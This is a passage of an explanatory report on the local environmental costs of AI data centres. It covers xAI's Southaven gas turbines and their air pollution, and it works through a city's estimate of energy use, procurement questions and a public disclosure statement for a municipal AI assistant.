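The list covers only data centres that Microsoft owns, so a community near a leased data centre would find nothing about it there. The listed sites account for 36% of the company's water withdrawals. The share is 55% in North America, 14% in Asia, and 6% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Deloitte, the accounting firm that reviewed Microsoft's main environmental figures, did not review this list.

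Microsoft reports its water withdrawals by location but not the share that evaporates, and it doesn't separate AI from other cloud computing. In June 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on major AI companies to publish their carbon, water and land footprints, according to ECOticias' *The following response from a chatbot may seem gratuitous and effortless* (2026). Even these disclosures would not cover pollutants from power sources that harm the health of people nearby.

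### Gas turbines in Southaven

xAI, an AI company that SpaceX owns, runs a data centre called Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Connecting a site of that size to the grid can take years, so in August 2025 an xAI subsidiary began installing gas turbines on trailers just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. It started with 18 and had 69 by July 2026, with a total capacity of about 1.8 gigawatts. Mississippi's environment department told xAI that the turbines needed no air permit, because they were "mobile" and would run for less than 12 months, as Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026) recounts.

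*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared hourly satellite readings from April to July 2026 with readings at the same hours and dates in the two previous years. Relative to the surrounding area, nitrogen dioxide near the turbines rose by about half of its earlier average level. No other location among 656 in urban areas of the US had such an unusual increase in any year since 2020. The increase grew as the turbine fleet grew and extended downwind, and emissions from two nearby power plants could not explain it.

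About 116,000 people live in the area of clearly raised pollution. Two-thirds of them are in Tennessee, 76% are Black and 27% live below the poverty line. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor with recent data is 25 kilometres away, so the regulatory network did not record the increase.

Nitrogen oxides also form fine particles that travel much further. Qiang and colleagues estimate that these particles cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year, with 82% of them outside Mississippi. Using a more recent study of how particles affect mortality raises the estimate to 8.5. Neither figure includes childhood asthma or ozone.

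The amount of pollution is in dispute. Qiang and colleagues calculated 216 kilograms an hour from the turbine models and their running time. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, used the same satellite instrument to measure the plume directly and found an average of 870 kilograms an hour after February 2026, about 19 times what they expect from the permanent plant that xAI is building. If deaths rise in proportion to emissions, the higher figure implies about 18 deaths a year instead of 4.4. Gas delivery records imply 181 to 309 kilograms an hour, which fits the lower figure, provided that the turbines perform as similar ones did in tests. The higher figure depends on multiplying the raw satellite result by 1.78, a correction based on seven power plants.

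Most of the pollution was avoidable. Only 14 of the 69 turbines had selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The other 55 generated 78% of the fleet's electricity from April to July and emitted 98% of its nitrogen oxides. Fitting SCR to every turbine would prevent about 88% of the estimated deaths.

A state has little incentive to require selective catalytic reduction (SCR) on a turbine that will soon leave. Qiang and colleagues calculate that SCR on a new turbine prevents damage worth about 1.5 times its cost over 30 years, but only 0.18 times its cost over one year. If Mississippi counted only damage within its borders, the benefit would be less than a third of the cost even over 30 years. The turbines can then move to another site, where the benefits of SCR would again be judged over a short period.

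xAI says it is removing the turbines as it brings a permitted 1.2-gigawatt plant into service, and that it is investing in emission controls and sound walls. It has a partial defence in the comparison with the grid. The fleet causes 3.6 times as much nitrogen-oxide damage per megawatt-hour as grid power, but roughly equal damage once sulphur dioxide and directly emitted particles count as well, because coal plants still supply part of the grid. With SCR, the turbines would do less damage than the grid.

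In July 2026 Mississippi ordered xAI to retire the turbines in stages, the last by July 2027. The state let 13 stay beyond the original 12 months and set no cap on the fleet's total emissions. Across the state line, a 2025 permit required selective catalytic reduction on 15 turbines at xAI's first Memphis data centre.

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued over xAI's Colossus data centre in April, seeking penalties of up to $124,400 per day of violation (Bloomberg Government, *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center*, 2026). The US Justice Department, the state's governor and a senior Pentagon official asked the court to dismiss the case (Route Fifty, *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit*, 2026). On 30 October a federal judge rejected xAI's argument that the turbines are exempt mobile sources and let the case proceed (Tom's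 Hardware, *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*). The court has not yet decided on penalties.

Cases like Southaven may become more common. US gas-fired capacity in development to power data centres directly nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 189 gigawatts. Nearly half of the proposed equipment is of types that pollute more than the most efficient gas plants.

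### Mines, factories and scrap

Making and discarding servers also harms other people. Accelerators and their circuit boards contain metals such as tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold. Some of these come from mines where armed groups profit from the trade or workers lack basic protection. Hardware factories expose workers to hazardous chemicals, and informal recyclers in poorer countries may burn or dissolve discarded boards to recover the metal.

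These harms depend on how much hardware companies buy, so watt-hours per prompt are a poor measure of them. Microsoft's emissions from capital goods, which include servers and buildings, rose 44% in the year to June 2025, much faster than its electricity use. That increase is only a rough sign of growing demand on suppliers. Microsoft's list by location doesn't include mines, chip factories or recycling yards, and carbon figures don't measure injuries or wages.

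The Montréal Declaration's equity principle covers working conditions from mining to recycling, including data processing and therefore the people who label training data. An assessor can ask the hardware supplier for its smelter list, independent factory audits and the name of the company that dismantles old machines. A low PUE or a renewable-energy certificate is not evidence about working conditions.

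The Montréal Declaration's equity principle does not mention people who live beside a data centre or its power plant, but its call for a "just and equitable society" is broad enough to include them. The declaration's solidarity principle more specifically calls for AI systems to help distribute individual and collective risks more equitably. The Southaven fleet instead adds to the risks of a poor, mostly Black area whose residents had no say over another state's decision.

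### What host communities and users gain

Data centres also bring money. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, argues that xAI's $20 billion investment will create thousands of jobs and protect residents from higher electricity rates, according to Our Tupelo (2026). Property taxes on expensive equipment can pay for schools and roads. The gain depends on the tax exemptions a state has granted and on how many jobs last beyond construction. It may also miss most of the people exposed to the pollution, since taxes on the Southaven plant go to Mississippi while most people in the polluted area live in Tennessee.

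A large new user can lower other customers' bills by sharing the fixed cost of the grid. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 terawatt-hours, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour towards those costs. A data centre that buys another 2 terawatt-hours brings this down to 8.3 cents if the existing grid can serve it. If serving the data centre requires $400 million a year of new plants and lines, the effect on bills depends on who pays under the contract. The charge rises to 11.7 cents if all customers share the cost, but still falls to 8.3 cents for the others if the data centre pays the $400 million itself.

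Cheaper serving also widens access to AI, because a provider that needs less computing per answer can more easily offer free or low-priced use to schools, clinics and people in poorer countries. This serves the equity principle, which calls for guaranteed access to digital tools, and blocking every data centre would make it harder. But the people who gain access are mostly not the people who breathe the exhaust, so a benefit to users can't by itself justify a harm to neighbours that the operator could prevent at little cost.

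In Southaven, controlling the turbines' nitrogen oxide emissions would cost very little per prompt. Qiang and colleagues estimate that selective catalytic reduction (SCR) on new turbines costs $13,100 to $14,300 per tonne of nitrogen oxides removed over 30 years. SCR removes about 0.42 kilograms per megawatt-hour, so it costs about $6 per megawatt-hour, or about $1.40 for a million prompts of 0.24 Wh. The cost is higher for turbines that operate for only a few years. Still, an operator that defends its service by citing a tiny footprint per prompt has to accept that the cost of controlling these emissions is also tiny per prompt.

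### Which costs a more efficient model reduces

| Local cost | Effect of halving a model's energy per task | What determines the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | None until companies ask for less grid capacity | Who pays for new plants and lines, and whose power PJM cuts first |
| Water at the site | Halves the model's own use if traffic stays the same | Location, cooling design and source of water |
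| Air pollution from turbines | Lower if the whole site uses less power | Exhaust controls, permits and which turbines run |
| Mining and manufacturing | Lower only if the provider buys fewer machines | Purchasing standards, audits and how long machines stay in use |

In a favourable case at Southaven, more efficient models would halve the electricity the turbines generate. Nitrogen oxides would then fall by about 63% if xAI switched off the turbines without SCR first, but by only 37% if it switched off the cleaner ones first. Mississippi's order doesn't require either sequence. Its current schedule retires all the turbines with SCR by the end of 2026 and lets many of the others run into 2027, so average emissions per kilowatt-hour will rise as the fleet shrinks.

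## Assessing and reporting one deployment

Suppose a large city plans to add an assistant to its website to answer residents' questions about permits, benefits, parking and rubbish collection. The city's software would use an API to call a model run by a commercial provider. The city has signed the Montréal Declaration, so it has to decide whether the service is justified, how much energy it may use and what to publish about it.

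The city forecasts 10 million prompts a month, but residents will ask far fewer questions because each question can take several prompts. *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, October 2025), describes how the government assistant of that name uses a language model to classify each question, write an answer from official web pages and check the answer before the user sees it. At three prompts per question, 10 million prompts would answer about 3.3 million questions.

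### Whether the city needs a language model

Lipstein (2026) advises public buyers that the most effective way to avoid AI's footprint is not to use it. Her handbook, *Greening AI in the Public Sector*, comes from the research institute Data & Society and the GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly local US public agencies. Defra, the British environment ministry, likewise tells teams in its *Sustainability* guidance to use a rule, a search or a simple script wherever one works. The city can run a small test of this by trying to answer a few hundred real questions from its call centre and search logs without a language model.

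The obvious alternative is a better search page. According to DSIT's record, people who tested GOV.UK Chat found it faster and easier than browsing the site, but only comparable to using the site's search. They also found it a better starting point for exploring a topic, because it draws on several pages at once. Search probably uses much less energy. The usual figure of 0.3 Wh per web search comes from a 2009 Google disclosure. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* describes it as dated and probably too high, and searching one city's website takes much less computation than searching the web.

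A small classifier could send each resident to the right page or department. In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, Zschache and Hartwig (2025) tested this kind of sorting at the German Environment Agency, using 378 public submissions about where to store nuclear waste, each belonging to one of 14 topics. The language models used far more energy than conventional classifiers and were no more accurate. However, the classifiers were trained on half of the submissions, while the language models got no training on them. A city with years of labelled enquiries could also train a classifier, but a classifier can't write an answer that combines three pages.

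Staff handle complicated cases best, but the city couldn't hire enough of them to answer every question. At five minutes each, 3.3 million questions would take about 280,000 hours a month, the work of about 1,700 full-time employees. Most of the assistant's traffic would therefore be questions that residents now look up themselves or never ask, so the city can't assume that each answer replaces a phone call.

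The test should also count wrong answers. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 90% accuracy, up from 76% in the earliest tests. If a tenth of the city assistant's answers were wrong, residents would get 330,000 wrong answers a month, and some would then phone anyway. New York's chatbot for business owners wrongly answered that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. The city took it down in February 2026, after the mayor put its cost at around half a million dollars, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

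Suppose the test shows that search handles questions answered on a single page, but the assistant does clearly better when an answer depends on several departments' rules. The city then offers the assistant only after a search has failed. The forecast of 10 million prompts a month is for this narrower service. The city should keep the test results as evidence that the service is proportionate.

### Estimating the electricity and emissions

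The provider publishes no energy figure, so the city starts from the estimates that Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft made for large models on busy servers. The table applies them to 10 million prompts a month and converts the result to emissions at 345 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour.

| Basis of the estimate | Wh per prompt | MWh a month | Tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
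| Median short prompt | 0.31 | 3.1 | 13 |
| Mean implied by their total for a billion short prompts | 0.73 | 7.3 | 30 |
| The same total with one prompt in ten a long reasoning prompt | 1.7 | 17 | 70 |

The city should plan on 7.3 MWh, not 3.1, because a median can't give a total. Three things separate 0.31 Wh from 0.73:

- Answer lengths have a long tail, so the median of 300 tokens goes with a mean of about 430, which raises the energy by a factor of 1.44.
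- Quiet hours, spare machines and networking add a factor of 1.31.
- The remaining factor of about 1.25 presumably comes from differences between models and between servers, which also pull the mean above the median.

The city's choice of whether to use reasoning mode accounts for the difference between 7.3 and 17 MWh. The city turns it off because questions about parking permits rarely need it.

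The main uncertainty is which model the provider runs. Applying the range from the earlier furniture-shop estimate to answers that average 430 tokens gives 0.24 to 1.5 Wh per prompt, or 10 to 61 tonnes a year. Token counts could also shift the estimate. Classifying a question and checking an answer produce only a few words, but writing the answer requires reading several retrieved pages, and the researchers assumed prompts of only 500 tokens. A week of logs from a pilot would let the city replace the assumed token counts with its own.

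The grid factor is also a stand-in. It is Google's 2024 average, used because the provider hasn't said where it will run the model. On a hydroelectric grid at 30 grams per kilowatt-hour, the estimate would fall from 30 tonnes to under 3. Neither figure includes emissions from making the hardware.

At 7.3 MWh a month, the assistant would use about 88 MWh a year, roughly what eight average American homes use. That is enough to justify a few days of assessment and a published figure, but not a research project.

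Public bodies have tended not to make this calculation. In its AI Playbook, quoted in Greener Services' *Take a green approach to AI used by the service*, the UK government tells teams to assess the environmental impact of an AI system before development begins. DSIT's record for GOV.UK Chat lists assessments of data protection and security but no environmental one. When a member of the House of Lords asked about the model's energy demands, the government replied that it had reviewed environmental considerations and expected a "negligible" impact. The reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains no figures.

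"Negligible" was almost certainly right for the test, because DSIT had capped it at 2,000 users for four weeks. Even at 100 questions per user and 2.2 Wh per question, the total would have been only 440 kWh. But in May 2026 the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) announced that the service was opening to all users of the GOV.UK app. A published figure for energy per question would have let anyone check whether "negligible" still applied.

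### A limit on the total and a target per prompt

The city sets a target for efficiency and a limit on consumption. By the second year, the average prompt must use no more than 0.6 Wh, and the whole service must never use more than 8 MWh a month, or about 33 tonnes a year. Suppose the provider then moves to a more efficient model while the assistant becomes popular:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
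| Prompts a month | 10 million | 20 million |
| Energy per prompt | 0.73 Wh | 0.51 Wh |
| Total a month | 7.3 MWh | 10.2 MWh |
| Target of 0.6 Wh per prompt | Not yet in force | Met |
| Limit of 8 MWh a month | Met | Broken |

Energy per prompt has fallen by 30%, but total energy consumption has risen by 40%. A city with only the efficiency target would report success. Dividing the energy limit by the energy per prompt gives the most prompts the city can serve within the limit, which is 15.7 million a month.

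The city could meet a limit on total consumption by making the assistant worse, because residents who get short, useless answers stop asking. The efficiency target doesn't prevent this either, so the city also needs a minimum share of questions that the assistant resolves.

Growth in use can also be worthwhile if it prevents other emissions. At 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, a question emits about 0.76 grams of CO2 equivalent. If a five-kilometre car trip to the town hall emits a kilogram, one avoided trip offsets about 1,300 questions, and the excess in year 2 equals about 760 trips a month. The city could reasonably raise its limit if a survey showed that the assistant had prevented that many. Exceeding the limit should therefore require the city to make a decision based on evidence. An automatic shutdown could cut residents off during a flood, when they need information most.

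AFNOR's *Référentiel général pour l'IA frugale*, France's frugal-AI specification, sets out a similar procedure. Organisations can give each project a carbon budget consistent with the Paris climate agreement, and can require a new project to retire an existing application of comparable impact. After launch, they should compare actual use with the forecast. If the two diverge, they must reassess the service and may have to redesign it or shut it down. Under this procedure, the city would need to cut 30 tonnes elsewhere before launch, perhaps by closing an old system that the assistant replaces.

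The limit has to be in units the city can measure. The city can't meter the provider's servers, but its bill shows how many tokens it used, so it can convert 8 MWh into a monthly token allowance and check its use against that every week. The conversion holds only while the model and its settings stay the same, so the city needs the provider to report any change.

National governments also face a gap between energy per prompt and total emissions. DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026) reports that energy per ChatGPT prompt has fallen tenfold since 2023, but estimates that AI computing could add 34 to 123 million tonnes to UK emissions over ten years. The tenfold fall probably comes from comparing the 3 Wh and 0.3 Wh estimates, which assumed answers of different lengths.

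### What to ask the provider

Lipstein's handbook suggests that public buyers request energy per task or token, a Software Carbon Intensity score, the data centre's PUE and WUE, and the model's size. Ecolab's *Engagement Kit for Frugal Artificial Intelligence Within Your Organisation* (2025), from the French environment ministry, recommends putting environmental clauses in calls for tenders, but getting usable answers is harder than asking for the information.

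Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied 39 forms that AI vendors had filled in for the GovAI Coalition. The form asks vendors how they measure performance and what results they get. In 21 of the 39 forms there were no results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a metric without giving a number. Vendors told the researchers that they saw the form as a chance to showcase their products. Some agencies nevertheless found vague answers useful as a starting point for a longer conversation. The city should therefore prepare its follow-up questions in advance:

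| Question in the tender | An answer the city can use | An answer that needs a follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| How much energy does the average prompt use at our prompt and answer lengths? | A mean in watt-hours, with the period it covers | A median, a star rating or "highly efficient" |
| What does that figure include? | A list that covers accelerators, the rest of the server, idle machines and cooling | "Industry-standard methodology" |
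| Where will our prompts run? | Named regions, with location-based emissions and water use per kilowatt-hour | A company-wide claim to use renewable power |
| Which model and default settings will we get, and how will you tell us about changes? | A named version, reasoning off, and 30 days' notice of any change | "Always our latest model" |
| What will you report for our account each quarter? | Kilowatt-hours, prompts and tokens for the same period | A link to the company's sustainability report |

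The city also has to decide how to score the replies. Lipstein reprints a scorecard from the UK government's central purchasing agency that gives no points for a company-wide carbon plan and full points for a detailed estimate of the product's emissions in the buyer's own environment. The scorecard rewards good evidence, but the score doesn't depend on how high the emissions are. A bidder whose model uses a lot of energy could therefore beat one whose model uses less but is not as well documented, so the city should score the amount of emissions separately.

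The handbook's model contract clause, written by Hugging Face, needs tightening in two places. It requires only "commercially reasonable efforts" to improve efficiency, which would be hard to enforce. It also treats a material deviation from the model's disclosed AI Energy Score as a possible breach, but the score's star ratings are relative, so the clause should use watt-hours instead. Lipstein notes that a Software Carbon Intensity score isn't designed for comparing vendors and works best for tracking one application over time.

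A large provider may refuse to answer a single city's questions. The tender can penalize refusal by assigning the bidder the top of the city's estimated range, 1.5 Wh per prompt, until it supplies better data. In *Governments Can Advance 'Greener AI' Through the Power of Procurement*, Lipstein (2026) reports that some suppliers told her they had measured and improved their performance because customers were asking more questions. She also warns that buying more efficient computing will achieve little for the climate while large technology companies keep their influence over public bodies.

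### The published statement

AFNOR's specification requires a company that publishes environmental figures for an AI service to state, among other things, the unit, the boundary, the assumptions, the sources of the method, the location of the computing and whether an outside party reviewed the result. AFNOR recommends updating the figures at least once a year. A company that calls its service frugal must also list likely side effects, such as equipment becoming obsolete sooner or much heavier use, and any countermeasures.

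A report should state energy use and the grid's carbon intensity separately. The Energy Institute, a professional body, estimated the energy behind Mistral's published figure of 1.14 grams of CO2 equivalent per answer. The estimate was about 42 Wh using France's grid average and 3.1 Wh using the American one. Both are probably too high, because Mistral's figure also includes emissions from making the hardware.

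The city's statement after its first year could fit on half a page:

> From January to December 2027, the city assistant used an estimated 88 MWh of electricity (range 29 to 178) and caused about 30 tonnes of CO2 equivalent (range 10 to 61). The city's limit is 96 MWh a year. The assistant processed 120 million prompts to answer 40 million questions, using about 2.2 Wh per question. These figures cover the provider's servers, idle capacity, networking and cooling, but not training, hardware manufacture, water, residents' devices or the city's own website. The provider gave no energy figure, so the city estimated energy from its token counts and published tests of open models. It calculated emissions using a grid average of 345 g per kWh and subtracted nothing for renewable-energy certificates or offsets. The city does not know the model's size or where it runs, and no outside reviewer has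 checked the estimate. Easier access may lead residents to ask more questions, and the city reviews the service if electricity use exceeds the limit. The city publishes its token counts and calculations alongside this statement, and the next update is due in February 2029.

Cities that already publish a record of each AI system, as DSIT does, can add these lines to it. Ecolab's kit also suggests showing users the energy or carbon impact of each query, with totals for that user and the whole organisation. The organisation's total matters most, because a resident who sees only the couple of watt-hours used by one question will rightly conclude that the question hardly matters.

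### How the same figures can mislead

Dividing the assistant's total energy by the number of residents' questions gives 2.2 Wh per question, about seven times Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh for a web search. A reviewer can use this calculation to check a misleading claim that a press officer could make from the numbers above, that the assistant "uses about as much energy per prompt as a web search". The claim compares Google's figure with the median prompt, 0.31 Wh. The median leaves out the energy used by long answers and idle machines, and a resident's question takes three prompts.

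Energy per prompt can fall even when a service uses more energy to answer each question. Suppose the city adds a fourth prompt to each question, a short safety check that uses 0.1 Wh. Energy per question rises from 2.2 to 2.3 Wh, but energy per prompt falls from 0.73 to 0.57 Wh, and the city could report a 22% improvement. The check may well be worth having, but it saves no energy. A reviewer should compare the number of prompts per question in both years before accepting any per-prompt figure.

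Comparisons with staff also need care. A five-minute phone call that keeps 100 watts of office equipment running uses 8.3 Wh, almost four times as much as an answer from the assistant. The assistant therefore saves energy only if at least about one answer in four replaces a call. Even then, total energy use may rise, because the office keeps its lights and computers on. The call centre's records from before and after the launch would settle whether the assistant saves energy.

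The city could also buy renewable-energy certificates and report zero emissions. Under AFNOR's rules, a provider that claims a positive environmental balance can't count offsets or purchases of low-carbon power, and must base the calculation on the data centres' locations. A reviewer should ask for the kilowatt-hours used and the local grid's emissions per kilowatt-hour, then multiply them.

Critics can also mislead by quoting an estimate for a different model. *Sustainable AI practices* (2025), a guide from the United Nations Development Programme, warns that 20 to 50 queries can consume 500 millilitres of fresh water, but that estimate is for GPT-3, a much older model. Applied to the city's 10 million prompts, it gives 100,000 to 250,000 litres a month. At the rates used earlier for cooling and power stations together, 7.3 MWh would take about 30,000 litres. An opponent who used the guide's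 estimate would be citing a UN agency accurately but overstating the assistant's water use three- to eightfold. A reviewer would find the error by checking which model the estimate describes.
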